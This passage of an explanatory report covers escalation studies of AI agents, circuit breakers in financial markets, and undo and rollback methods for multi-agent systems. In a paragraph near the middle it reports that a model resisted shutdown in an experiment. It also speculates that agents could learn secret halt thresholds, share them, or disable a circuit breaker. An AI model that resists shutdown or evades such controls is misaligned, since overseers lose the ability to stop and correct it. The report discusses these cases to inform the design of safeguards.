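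Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned its first choice of animal in only 10 of 40 games, and only once in each of those, so the researchers couldn't calculate a score for it. This was probably not a sunk-cost effect, because Sonnet 4.5 also rarely switched in another game in the same study, where switching destroyed no progress. In that game, players chose which of six potions to learn to make. Sonnet 4.5 chose the same potion as in the previous turn 93% of the time, although it got the recipe right in only 7% of turns. GPT-5 also repeated its choices in that game, but mostly with a recipe that worked.

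Both models are more than a year old, and Molinaro and colleagues ran GPT-5 with its reasoning set to a minimum. The models' scores are therefore weak evidence of how the leading models of late 2026 would behave with more reasoning.

### Pairs of agents

In another of their studies, Barkett and colleagues had two copies of o4-mini exchange three rounds of messages before dividing the money, always after bad results. The pair escalated in 249 of 251 trials (99.2%) when they were equals, but in 115 of 249 (46.2%) when one was a vice-president and the other an assistant.

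These percentages are hard to interpret because Barkett and colleagues don't define how they scored escalation in pairs. Working alone, the responsible model never gave a failing division more than $8 million of the $20 million. If escalation meant giving the failing division more than half, the rate rose from zero for one agent to 99.2% for two equals. But if it meant concentrating the money in either division, a pair that moved everything out of the failing one would also have counted as escalating.

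The published figures are too inconsistent to settle this. Barkett and colleagues report that the average share of money going to the consumer products division was 0.992 for equal pairs and 0.462 for unequal ones. Given the group sizes, the overall average must be about 0.73, but they report 0.487. The two group figures are identical to the escalation rates, so somebody may have copied them into the wrong column. Elsewhere, the paper even lists the paired study among those in which the model behaved rationally.

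Two agents could plausibly talk each other into a bad investment. Vaid's experiments showed that agents readily copy a teammate's cheat, and two copies of one model probably share the same blind spots. But the 99.2% figure deserves little weight until someone repeats the study with a clear definition of escalation and scores a single agent the same way.

### Why the results conflict

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things.

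| Study | The past investment | How researchers measured persistence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barkett and colleagues, one agent | $10 million in a story | Dollars given to the same division | Less money after bad results |
| Bose | A sentence about past spending | Change in how often the model continued | No effect |
| Xiao and Yu | Ten failed searches | Whether the agent ever tried the useful route | Small effect in seven models, large in one, none in one |
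| Molinaro and colleagues | A partly filled net | How much the player had to gain before leaving | From too little persistence to far too much |

In the two business stories, the agent could read that the project was doing badly. Business courses also teach people to abandon failing projects, and that lesson probably appears many times in these models' training data. In the search task and the fishing game, the agent had to work out from its own results that it should change course. Models that can state the rule about sunk costs may therefore still persist because they don't recognise when it applies. This would resemble the case of the manager who calculates correctly from wrong forecasts.

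The effect also depends on the model. Xiao and Yu gave nine models the same task, and the drop in switching ranged from zero to 63.5 points. Barkett and colleagues tested one model, as did Bose, so neither result supports a general claim about AI. No model appears in more than one of the four studies, so we cannot separate differences between models from differences between tasks when comparing the studies.

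None of these experiments resembles a large group of agents working on a project for weeks. The agents had neither their own money nor a lasting reputation, nobody outside the experiments relied on their work, and the longest tasks ran for a couple of hundred turns. At Shoreham, the strongest pressures to continue came from things that all four studies left out, such as a company's solvency, a school's budget and a federal policy.

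A better test would give groups of agents the same unfinished project, with the same remaining costs and benefits, and vary only how much they had already spent. Some groups would have started the project and others would have inherited it, and single agents would face the same choice for comparison. Researchers could then add other agents whose work depended on the project. If the groups persisted only when cancelling would harm those agents, they might be taking that real harm into account. If they persisted more as past spending rose, with nothing else changed, that would be escalation.

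## Do circuit breakers keep the damage small?

A circuit breaker can stop a group that won't stop by itself. It halts activity automatically once a measured quantity, such as a share price, crosses a threshold. In the earlier model of mistakes that attract dependent actions, stopping everyone after four hours instead of eight reduced the number of actions to repair from 64,300 to 7,667. Those 7,667 would still need repair, because a halt prevents new commitments but doesn't reverse existing ones. A halt can also do harm if agents who expect it rush to act before it happens.

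### Four kinds of halt

American exchanges halt all share trading when the S&P 500 share index falls far enough below its previous close. A central data system checks the index once a second from 9:30 each morning. A 7% fall stops trading for 15 minutes, a 13% fall stops it for another 15, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day. The first two halts can each happen only once a day, and only before 3:25 p.m. After either halt, each stock's main exchange matches the waiting orders in an auction at a single price, and normal trading resumes.

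Price bands cover single stocks. Each band extends 5% either side of the stock's average price over the previous five minutes for large companies, and 10% for most others. Exchanges block trades outside the band. If the price stays at the edge for 15 seconds, the stock's main exchange pauses trading for five minutes.

An exchange can also pause trading in one of its own products. The Chicago exchange CME does this when a chain of stop orders could push a futures price too far. A stop order is an instruction to sell automatically if the price falls to a set level, so each sale can lower the price enough to trigger the next order.

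Finally, a trading firm can have a kill switch that cuts off its own orders. European rules require firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders at once. In 2012, Knight Capital had no procedure for disconnecting its faulty router.

| Type | Quantity measured | Who or what triggers it | What it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market-wide halt | Fall in the S&P 500 since the previous close | An automatic system | All trading in American shares and share options |
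| Price band | One stock's price against its recent average | An automatic system and the stock's main exchange | Trades outside the band, then all trades in that stock |
| Exchange pause | Sudden price moves, technical faults or pending news | The exchange's software or staff | Trading in one product |
| Kill switch | One firm's orders, positions or losses | The firm's staff or software, sometimes its broker | That firm's new and waiting orders |

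In all four cases, traders keep what they have already bought. Suppose a faulty program has bought 10,000 shares at $50 with borrowed money when a halt begins. Its owner can't sell during the halt, and the lender can still demand repayment. If trading resumes at $46, the owner has lost $40,000. A kill switch would have cancelled the orders that nobody had yet accepted, but not the purchases.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

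The best evidence for a short pause comes from the 2010 "flash crash". Staff of the SEC and the CFTC, the American futures regulator, reconstructed the crash in reports cited here as the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010).

Shares were already falling that afternoon amid worries about European debt. At 2:32 a fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against losses on its shares. Its program was set to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and then began trading them rapidly among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200.

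All this trading raised the volume without bringing in new buyers. If volume rises from 10,000 contracts a minute to 50,000 because the same firms are trading with one another, a program set to sell 9% of the volume increases its sales from 900 contracts a minute to 4,500. The E-mini fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes.

At 2:45:28, CME's automatic pause stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose. CME Group (2010) credited the pause with letting traders enter, change or cancel orders. CME had an interest in saying so, and the price might have turned anyway, but the timing suggests that the pause helped. The fund company's program kept selling until about 2:51 while prices rose, so the recovery did not depend on removing the original seller.

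The pause did not stop individual stocks from falling, and some later traded for a penny. Many trading firms' systems had paused automatically when prices moved sharply. Each pause protected the firm from buying at a bad price, but together the pauses removed buyers that the rest of the market needed. A kill switch can therefore limit one firm's losses while increasing the total losses of the group.

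The market-wide circuit breaker did not trigger, because the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies fell about 9% and the first threshold was then 10%. Even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading, because the rules allowed no halt at that level after 2:30 p.m.

CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) describes the first fix, approved in June. If a stock moved 10% within five minutes, every American exchange had to stop trading it for five minutes. Otherwise, sellers shut out of one exchange could have gone to another. Price bands later replaced these halts, and regulators lowered the market-wide thresholds to their present levels.

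### China's four days

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 1 January 2016, after a crash the previous summer. A 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day.

On 4 January, the first trading day, the index had fallen 5% by 1:12 p.m. Trading resumed after a 15-minute halt, and by 1:33 the index was down 7%. On 7 January, the first halt came at 9:42 a.m., and the index reached the second threshold one minute after trading resumed, according to DW. The regulator suspended the rule that night.

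The thresholds were only two percentage points apart, and crossing the second stopped trading until the next day, so anyone who still wanted to sell after the first halt had good reason to do it at once. The United States had run into the same problem in October 1997, when a first halt ended at 3:06 p.m. and prices reached the second threshold by 3:30. American officials concluded that the thresholds had been too low and too close together. The thresholds were set in index points, so they became smaller in percentage terms as the Dow rose. The 350-point fall that stopped trading in 1997 was only 4.5%.

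China's regulator acknowledged that the rule had a "magnet effect" that led investors to sell as the index approached a threshold, as Shine's *Regulator dumps circuit breaker* reports. But the regulator said the rule was not the main reason for the slump, according to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016). That is plausible, since Chinese shares fell much further later in January without a circuit breaker.

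Jian, Zhu and colleagues, in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, studied second-by-second prices of Chinese index futures. As the index approached a threshold for halting trading, sudden price jumps became more likely, but further small falls did not, and ordinary volatility hardly changed. Traders also became more eager to trade immediately, while the supply of waiting orders did not grow. The researchers found no link between jumps and distance to the threshold in a period without circuit breakers, when the index fell far enough that it would have triggered a halt.

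This comparison helps separate the rule's effect from that of a falling market. But the rule lasted only four trading days. Jian and colleagues say there was no major economic news in those days, which is doubtful because China's central bank set a noticeably weaker exchange rate on 7 January and a ban on share sales by large investors was about to expire.

### Four halts in March 2020

American share prices fell 7%, enough to halt trading, four times in ten days as COVID-19 spread. The exchanges and FINRA reviewed the halts at the SEC's request in the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021).

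| Date | Time of halt | Largest fall that day | Fall at the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | 8.0% | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | 12.2% | 12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | 9.8% | 5.2% |

On 16 March the halt came one second after the opening, before most of the stocks in the index had begun regular trading. Futures had already fallen to their overnight limits before each of the first three halts. Investors were responding to news that had arrived while the stock market was closed, so a pause was unlikely to reverse the fall.

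The Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. Every stock in the index reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt, and quoted prices soon became less volatile. The group also found no evidence of a magnet effect. On 11 March the index fell 6.1%, then rose again before reaching the 7% threshold. On the four days with halts, it fell well past 7% but never reached 13%.

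These arguments are not very strong. A magnet effect concerns how traders behave before a halt, so further falls afterwards are little evidence about the effect. Volatility might also have subsided without the halts. And the exchanges were assessing their own rules, with advice from large trading firms.

Other studies of the same four halts found mixed effects. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* reports that volatility and spreads (the gap between the best prices offered by buyers and sellers) rose just after trading resumed, but that investors also bought more of the stocks that had fallen furthest. The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' own trade body, presents another study in *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*. According to Investment Executive, that study found that selling pressure eased after the halts,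 though spreads widened.

The halts also took time to reach everyone. The data system promptly stopped trading in more than 9,000 stocks and funds, but its messages did not reach CME. CME's staff learned of each halt on a conference call and stopped futures trading by hand about a minute later. Traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts in the meantime, and nobody cancelled those trades. Options exchanges did cancel about 5,000 trades sent for reporting after the halts had begun.

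### Why traders rush towards a threshold

Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) show in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* how a halt can make a market less stable even if every trader understands the halt perfectly. A 2017 draft by Chen, Petukhov and Wang models the mechanism with two investors who disagree about how fast a company's dividend will grow.

Suppose the optimist thinks a share is worth $110 and the pessimist thinks it is worth $90. While the market is open, the price is an average of the two values weighted by the investors' wealth, so it is $100 if they are equally rich. The optimist has borrowed money to buy extra shares and plans to sell some if the price falls. If the market closes, the optimist can't sell, and a large enough fall before it reopens would leave the optimist unable to repay the loan. The optimist therefore has to sell all the shares bought with borrowed money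 by the time of the halt. The only buyer is the pessimist, so the price drops to about $90, even though nothing about the company has changed.

The drop is larger when the pessimist is poor. A pessimist with 10% of the wealth has little influence on the price while the market is open, so the price stands at $108, but it still has to fall to about $90 at closure. A market full of confident, indebted investors may therefore look safe and yet have the largest price drop when it closes.

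Investors anticipate this. As the price nears the threshold, the optimist sells early to avoid being caught by the halt, and those sales push the price closer to the threshold. This is the magnet effect, in which a circuit breaker makes the price more likely to reach the threshold. The model predicts that as the threshold approaches, volatility will rise faster and faster, large falls will become more likely than large rises, and trading will surge. A regulator who uses price records from before the rule existed will therefore underestimate how often halts will happen, and may set the threshold too tight.

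In the draft's model, a circuit breaker prevents some of the largest falls within a day by closing the market, but it makes medium-sized swings more common. The market then stays closed until the end of the period, which resembles China's second threshold more than a 15-minute pause.

Whether a halt leaves investors better off depends on why they trade. In the 2017 draft, they trade only to share risk, as when a retired couple sells shares to a younger investor who can wait longer. Stopping such trades can only do harm. The 2024 version also allows for irrational speculation, in which investors trade on mistaken beliefs and make themselves poorer on average. A halt can then protect them from those losses. The overall effect depends on which motive matters more, and a regulator cannot determine that by watching prices.

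Chen and colleagues tested their predictions on E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020, as Vereckey describes in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*. They measured how trading changed as the market approached the nearest threshold. Volatility rose at an accelerating rate, sharp falls became more likely and volume increased, broadly as the model predicted.

A market close to its threshold has also just fallen a long way, and big falls tend to make markets volatile with or without a circuit breaker. The test therefore supports the model but does not prove that fear of a halt caused the change. The Chinese comparison helps because it includes a large fall with no circuit breaker in place, but it covers a much shorter period.

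### When halts calm a market

Theory also gives good reasons to expect halts to help. When prices move fast, buyers can't know what price their orders will get, so careful ones stay away. A pause gives them time to see how much others want to sell and to bring money to the market. Sifat and Mohamad (2020), in *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets*, trace this argument through several decades of research and find that the evidence for and against a magnet effect remains inconsistent. Most of that evidence concerns limits on single stocks, because market-wide halts are rare.

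Differences between the rules may explain part of the disagreement. Cho and colleagues (2003) found a magnet effect in Taiwan, where a stock at its daily limit could not trade beyond it until the next day. Abad and Pascual (2007) found none in Spain, where reaching a limit led to an auction lasting about five minutes. Traders have little reason to rush if they can trade again in five minutes. The five-second pause in 2010 and China's closures fit this pattern, but these are too few cases to establish it.

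Whether a halt helps also depends on why the price moved. A pause can break a loop of automatic selling, but it doesn't remove the reason for a fall caused by bad news. Winkelmann and Yao (2026), in *Breaking news*, examined E-mini halts that came immediately after economic data releases. Prices systematically departed from the level the news justified, mostly by overshooting it, because the halts stopped traders from working out the right price when they most needed to.

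A threshold based only on price can't distinguish a selling loop from bad news. Hui Chen told Vereckey that relying on price alone is "probably not a great idea" and that regulators should look for direct evidence of disorderly trading. One alternative is to trigger halts on volatility. Suppose an index falls 7% steadily over five hours one day and 7% in five minutes on another. A 7% price threshold would stop trading on both days, but a volatility threshold could stop it only on the second, when buyers are more likely to have disappeared.

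Other triggers would depend on whether buyers are still present. In 1992, Ananth Madhavan suggested tying the trigger to recent trading volume and spreads, and replacing the halt with periodic auctions so that trading never stops completely. *Optimal execution and speculation with trade signals* (2023) models a halt that begins when an order would leave too few offers to trade with. Such triggers avoid stopping a market that is working, but they are harder for ordinary investors to follow and don't necessarily remove the magnet effect. A trader who can estimate volatility or spreads can still see a halt approaching and try to get out first.

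### What should a halt for AI agents measure?

AI agents can act faster than anyone can supervise them, so Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Virtual Agent Economies* for setting up safeguards in advance. They warn that a flash crash among agents could spill over into the human economy.

A second paper, *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), proposes circuit breakers for markets in which agents buy services from one another. Possible triggers include a sudden rise in transactions between agents, one group taking an unusual share of the computing power, or agents creating new tools very quickly. Once triggered, the breakers might first raise transaction charges or limit how often the fastest agents can act, and in the worst case pause all non-essential activity.

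*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends watching for agents that act alike, for example by switching from one marketplace to another at the same time. It also recommends a compulsory delay between every agent's decision and its action in the market. A constant delay gives agents no threshold to race towards, but it slows good actions as well as bad ones, and it helps only if somebody uses the time to check them.

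These are proposals, not test results, and choosing a trigger is harder than in a stock market. Speed is easy to measure, but a group of agents can make an expensive mistake at its normal pace. If a shop's purchasing agents place 1,000 orders an hour and all rely on a wrong exchange rate, an alarm set at 3,000 orders an hour won't sound. The same alarm may sound during a busy holiday sale, when nothing is wrong.

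A limit on exposure would catch more of these mistakes. The shop could stop its agents once they had made $50,000 of payments that nobody had yet checked against a second source. This would cap the loss even if no one noticed the wrong exchange rate, because the limit depends only on the amount at stake. However, it would regularly interrupt the agents' work when checking fell behind. The agents would also need to share one limit, since 100 agents with separate limits of $50,000 could together spend $5 million.

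### Would agents try to beat the halt?

The magnet effect requires agents that know roughly where the threshold is, can tell that it is near, and would lose something by waiting. AI agents could easily meet all three conditions. An agent told to book one of the last hotel rooms in a city has good reason to hurry if it expects the booking system to freeze. If hundreds of agents reason the same way, their bookings will cause the freeze.

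The way a halt ends may make this worse. *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes that full operation resume after someone has classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it. This is sensible for safety, but nobody would know in advance how long the halt would last, so an agent would have more to lose than a trader facing a 15-minute halt.

Tomašev and colleagues would keep the details of monitoring secret from the agents. That should help at first, but agents that have been through several halts could estimate the thresholds. They might also share them, as the agents on the message board before the attack on Hugging Face readily shared what they had learned. Making halts less disruptive for honest agents may work better. A booking system could hold each agent's place in the queue and keep quoted prices valid until it reopened, so agents would have little reason to rush.

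An agent might also disable the circuit breaker. In 2025 Palisade Research gave AI models a series of maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they could finish. OpenAI's o3 prevented the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when Palisade instructed it to allow the shutdown. The model is old now, but the experiment shows why a circuit breaker should run on a system that the agents it controls cannot alter.

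### Half-finished tasks

A halt rarely interrupts a stock trade halfway, because a trade either happens or doesn't, but an AI agent's task may take dozens of steps. If a halt begins after an agent has cancelled a customer's hotel room but before it has booked another, the customer has no room, which is worse than if the agent had never started or had been allowed to finish.

The operator could let agents finish the tasks they have started and refuse only new ones. If 300 agents are working and 30 of them are using a wrong price, this avoids 270 needless interruptions but allows 30 more mistaken payments. Stopping every agent at once prevents those payments but leaves 300 tasks for someone to inspect. A compromise is to let each agent continue to the next point where it can safely wait, and to block payments, deletions and messages to outsiders in the meantime. The designers of each task would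 have to mark those points beforehand. The hotel agent, for example, should book the new room before it cancels the old one, if the new booking is refundable.

Agents also pass work to other agents, so Tomašev and colleagues want the system to track every delegated sub-task. Stopping one agent would then also stop the work it has started elsewhere. This is difficult when the agents belong to different companies because, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out, no single organisation controls the whole system. CME's one-minute delay in 2020 shows what can happen when one participant learns of a halt by telephone. In a minute, 1,000 agents each acting once a second would take 60,000 actions.

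Restarting needs as much planning as stopping. After a pause, an agent may work from old prices or try to buy something that has sold out. If every agent resumes at once, the backlog could overload the system and trigger another halt. Stock markets handle a similar problem with reopening auctions, which collect orders and set a new price before normal trading resumes. Agents could likewise check their information first and restart in small groups, starting with those whose tasks leave a customer worse off if delayed.

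American exchanges also rehearse the market-wide halt, in tests their data systems run four times a year. While preparing for a 2019 test, the exchanges discovered that they had different plans for reopening the day after a full closure, and they agreed on a common procedure before they ever needed it.

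## Can AI agents be given a reliable undo?

After a halt, somebody still has to repair what the agents have already done. A person can repair a few bookings by hand, but thousands of actions require an automated procedure. Most designs for such a procedure build on sagas, a database technique that pairs each step of a task with a compensating step.

### Sagas

In *Sagas*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting long tasks into small transactions that each unlock their records as soon as they finish, so that other transactions don't have to wait for the whole task. If a five-step saga fails during step four, the database cancels that step and then compensates for steps three, two and one, in that order. The saga ends with either all its steps completed or every completed step compensated for.

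Compensating for a step means reversing its effect on the current data, not restoring the old data. Suppose a flight has 40 seats booked, a saga books one more, and then three other customers book one each, which makes 44. If the saga fails, its compensation has to subtract one from the current number, leaving 43. Restoring the original 40 would erase the other three customers' bookings.

### A trip with a failed cancellation

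*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) uses the example of a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne. Suppose an AI agent books the trip in the order below, at these invented prices, and finds at the last step that the return flight is full.

| Step | Price | Compensation | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Flight to Berlin | $900 | Cancel the ticket | $200 |
| 2. Berlin hotel | $600 | Cancel by 6 p.m. today | None |
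| 3. Train to Cologne | $80 | Return the ticket | $10 |
| 4. Cologne hotel | $250 | Cancel the room | None |
| 5. Flight home | Full | Nothing to undo | None |

The agent cancels the Cologne hotel and the train, but then the Berlin hotel's website returns an error. Undoing the trip would have cost $210 if every cancellation had worked, but it will cost $810 if the hotel's cancellation deadline passes before the agent gets through.

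Garcia-Molina and Salem call a system in this position stuck because it can neither finish the saga nor abandon it. They suggest giving each compensation a backup method, such as emailing the hotel, or calling in a person. They admit that calling in a person is inelegant but consider it practical. A stuck saga holds no locks, so other customers' bookings can go ahead while someone fixes it, but the hotel's deadline still applies.

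One failed cancellation shouldn't stop the others. The example code in Temporal's *Saga Pattern*, a guide to software for running long tasks, logs the failure and continues with the remaining compensations, so here the agent would still cancel the outbound flight. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern* adds that compensations don't have to run in exact reverse order, and that some can run at the same time. This agent should have started with the Berlin hotel, which had a deadline that day.

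Trying again can also do harm. The hotel may have cancelled the room, and the error may only mean that its reply got lost. Cancelling again would be harmless, but repeating a refund would send the money twice. Restate, which makes similar software, therefore tells developers to make every compensation safe to repeat, for example with an identifier that lets the other company recognise a duplicate request.

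Finishing a task is sometimes cheaper than undoing it. Garcia-Molina and Salem call this forward recovery, in which the system returns to a saved point and completes the remaining steps. If flying home a day later would add $120, including another night in Cologne, the traveller should pay that rather than spend $210 to undo the trip.

### SagaLLM, STRATUS and POLAR

SagaLLM applies sagas to teams of AI agents. In Chang and Geng's design, separate agents book flights, hotels and trains, and another tracks the budget. The system stores each completed action and its compensating action outside the agents' memory, along with a graph of which bookings depend on which. If a flight falls through, the system can use the graph to find the hotel nights and trains it should cancel.

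The outside record matters because models can lose track of what has already happened. In one test, Pat had reached Boston airport at 12:40 to collect two friends, and the models had to revise the plan when an accident at 1:00 tripled travel times. DeepSeek R1 scheduled Pat to leave for the airport at 1:05, even though Pat had already arrived. An agent that makes this kind of mistake can't identify which actions it needs to undo.

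Chang and Geng report that only SagaLLM handled the accident correctly. But they tested it on just four scheduling problems in March 2025 and give no success rate over repeated runs. The problems involved no real bookings, so the tests are little evidence that SagaLLM's cancellations would work.

*POLAR* describes STRATUS, a team of agents that repairs faults in cloud computing systems through short batches of actions. An undo agent lists the actions in each batch and reverses them if a measure of the fault's severity gets worse. This keeps the detection delay short, but only for harm that the measure covers. A repair that brings a website back but deletes last week's records might not be reversed. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud systems, lists STRATUS among practices for which the evidence comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

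*POLAR* presents a gate that checks whether an action can be reversed before the agent takes it. For each tool that changes something, a person records which other tool reverses it and how much the reversal loses. The gate scores the reversal path from 0 to 1 according to its weakest step, and blocks the action if the score is below 0.8. If the loss from cancelling a booking is rated at 0.1, the score is at most 0.9 and the agent may book. If the loss is 0.3, the gate blocks the booking. The path is only a prediction, since nobody has tried it yet.

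The researchers tested six models on customer-service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. The gate raised the average task score in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. On airline tasks, the small model Qwen3-8B improved from 0.35 to 0.46, while the stronger Qwen3.5-27B fell from 0.66 to 0.54. The stronger model also fell on retail tasks, from 0.38 to 0.17. A capable agent makes fewer mistakes for the gate to prevent, and it probably loses more when the gate blocks something the customer wanted. A simplified version of SagaLLM's approach raised the score in 7 combinations. These scores measure how well the agents completed their tasks, not how much harm either method prevented.

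### How far back should an agent go?

Zhai and colleagues studied what an agent should do when its user changes the instructions partway through a task. Their rule is to find the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instructions and return to the step just before it. The agent compensates for what followed where it can, and then makes a new plan. They prove that this is the cheapest place to return to under three assumptions:

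1. The work up to a given step fits the new instructions exactly when every compensable or irreversible action in it does.
2. Going further back never makes compensation cheaper.
3. Going further back never reduces the amount of discarded work.

This follows because the conflicting action would remain if the agent returned to any later step, and both costs would be at least as high if it went back further.

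However, the proof compares only points along a single sequence of steps. If an agent books the wrong room at step 4 and the right flight at step 6, the rule requires cancelling both, even if cancelling the flight costs £80. An agent with a dependency graph could cancel only the room. The second assumption can also fail, for example if a tour operator will cancel a whole package for free but charges £30 to remove one night.

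Zhai and colleagues tested the rule in 1,008 runs with DeepSeek-V3, on tasks of 12 to 15 steps, such as planning an event. In each run, a new instruction contradicted something the agent had already done. Another AI model rated the results from 1 to 5. The last column of the table counts tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes.

| Response to the new instruction | Quality | Steps discarded | Tokens |
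|---|---|---|---|
| Known from the start (ideal case) | 3.79 | 0 | 77,000 |
| Undo everything and restart | 3.17 | 11.41 | 117,000 |
| Return to the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 | 137,000 |
| Continue without undoing anything | 2.78 | 0 | 137,000 |
| Ignore the instruction | 1.99 | 0 | 110,000 |

Returning to the earliest conflict discarded 14.6 times fewer steps than a full restart, with no detectable difference in quality. It also needed fewer repairs, 0.78 per run compared with 3.44. But it used 17% more tokens, so it saves money only if the discarded steps and repairs it avoids would cost more than the extra computing.

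The experiment used simulated tools, so a hotel booking tool would lose a cancellation request or dispute a refund only if a programmer had made it do so. The agents also discarded less than one step on average, which suggests that the conflicting action was usually recent. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about mistakes that nobody notices until much later.

An agent that is rolled back may also repeat its mistake, especially if it has forgotten the first attempt. If it remembers too much, it may act as if it still has a reservation that the rollback cancelled. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that restores the agent's view of its current situation but keeps general lessons, such as which routes failed. This raised average success rates by up to 6.57 percentage points. The system saves a copy of the whole environment before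 every action, which is possible in a simulation but not with a real hotel.

### When a colleague has changed the same file

Restoring an old copy can erase a colleague's later work, as with the client's itinerary file. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file and then compared three ways of undoing the edit. Each result in the table held for all four versions of the file.

| Colleague's later edit | Restore the old copy | Restore only if nobody has edited since | Merge the versions |
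|---|---|---|---|
| None | Works | Works | Works |
| Different paragraph | Erases the colleague's work | Makes no change | Removes only the agent's edit |
| Same line | Erases the colleague's work | Makes no change | Makes no change |

Merging is the best of the three, but when two people have changed the same line, somebody has to choose between their changes. The same problem occurred in a database where an agent created a table and a colleague added a row to it. Deleting the table to undo the agent's work also deleted the colleague's row.

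The worst result came from Git, software that records each saved version of a project. An agent saved a mistaken version, and a colleague then saved another. The standard command for going back one version removed the colleague's version from the history and left the agent's mistake in place. Checking first that the latest version was still the agent's own prevented this. "Undo the last action" is therefore dangerous when several agents share a project, because the last action may be somebody else's.

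People also disagree about which actions an agent can undo. To check the labels in Waghmare and Sufi's draft registry, Sufi reviewed 150 of its tools and rated 148. Only 75 of those ratings matched the draft label, while 67 were more cautious and 6 were less cautious. The sample included all 31 tools labeled fully restorable in the registry, but Sufi gave only two tools that label.

Sufi helped write the study and approved most of the ratings in batches after an AI system suggested them, so this check was not independent. Some of the disagreement came from different assumptions about who might see a change or who would make the repair. An operator should therefore test an undo on the actual system before relying on a label.

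### One agent's undo needs the others

Suppose three agents are preparing a conference. The first reserves a hall, the second orders 200 lunches for delivery there, and the third has the address printed on badges. The first agent then finds it booked the wrong date. It can cancel the hall by itself, but not the lunches or the badges, and the other agents may already have missed their cancellation deadlines.

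Sagas avoid long waits by letting other agents use a step's results before the whole task has finished. Garcia-Molina and Salem note that the system can then compensate for a step without first compensating for a parallel step that used its data. This prevents a cascading abort, but in the example it would leave 200 lunches on their way to an empty hall. When a single saga runs several processes at once, a central component can stop them all and compensate for their work. Agents belonging to a hall, a caterer and a printer have no such component, so the first agent can only ask the others to stop and compensate for their own work.

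The others may have good reason to refuse. If moving the conference would save the first agent's owner $500 but cost the caterer $800, it would be better to keep the original booking and find another solution. Neither agent can work this out unless they share these figures, and each has a reason to exaggerate its own.

Restoring one agent to an earlier checkpoint can make the problem worse. If the agent paid a caterer after that checkpoint, it may have no record of the payment once restored and pay again. Waghmare and Sufi cite a system called ACRFence that guards against this by recording irreversible effects and restricting what a restored agent may retry.

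Few researchers have worked on these problems. The survey *Always-On Agents* calls rollback "the rarest capability" and concludes that researchers have paid more attention to storing and retrieving an agent's information than to repairing it after a mistake. Researchers also seldom measure recovery. The survey proposes a test that scores both the quality of a system's answers and how well it repairs its records, but includes only a pilot of it.

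### How often would a person have to approve?

If an agent can't reliably undo an action, it could ask a person first. Waghmare and Sufi's gate prompts a person before any action that the agent can't undo exactly, and it also checks for data leaving the system. To estimate how often it would prompt someone, they applied it to recordings of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, doing tasks such as customer service and banking.

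In 1,209 harmless runs, the gate would have required approval 1,904 times, or for about one in every five actions. Only 119 of the 770 runs that originally succeeded would have finished without an approval request. A business whose agents completed 1,000 such tasks an hour would receive about 1,575 requests in that time. Reviewing them at 30 seconds each would be full-time work for 13 people, and they would probably start approving requests without reading them.

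A much simpler rule, under which the agent asks before every action that changes anything, would have produced 1,895 requests, so the detailed classification saved no human attention. But in 29 runs where an attacker had manipulated the agent and the harmful action could be identified, the gate would have stopped all 29 attacks, compared with 18 for the simpler rule. The whole difference came from the gate treating visits to web pages as a possible way for data to leak. Asking only about the most serious actions would have cut requests to 1,087 but caught only 9 of the 29 attacks.

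These are projections, because nobody approved or refused anything, but they show that a cautious gate can generate many approval requests even when nothing is wrong. Saving a private copy before editing a file would have removed only one of the 1,904 requests. Most of the others concerned actions that a saved copy can't reverse.

### Making mistakes cheaper before they happen

Operators can instead arrange the work so that fewer mistakes need a difficult repair. The main methods make different demands on time and attention:

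| Method | Cost in speed | Cost in human attention |
|---|---|---|
| Staging (reserve first, confirm later) | An extra step, plus any wait before confirming | Little, unless a person confirms |
| Delayed sending | Every message waits | None, unless someone checks the queue |
| Spending limit | None until the agents reach it, then work stops | Setting the limit and deciding when to raise it |
| Backup before each change | Usually small | None until a restoration, then sorting out later edits |
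| Approval of irreversible steps | Seconds if someone is ready, hours overnight | Rises with every request |

Staging works well when the other company offers it. Restate describes booking systems that let software reserve first and then confirm or cancel. These systems usually release an unconfirmed reservation after a set time, so even a crashed agent leaves little to repair. But reservations can cause trouble when many agents make them. If 500 agents each hold two rooms while they compare prices, a city with 800 free rooms will look full.

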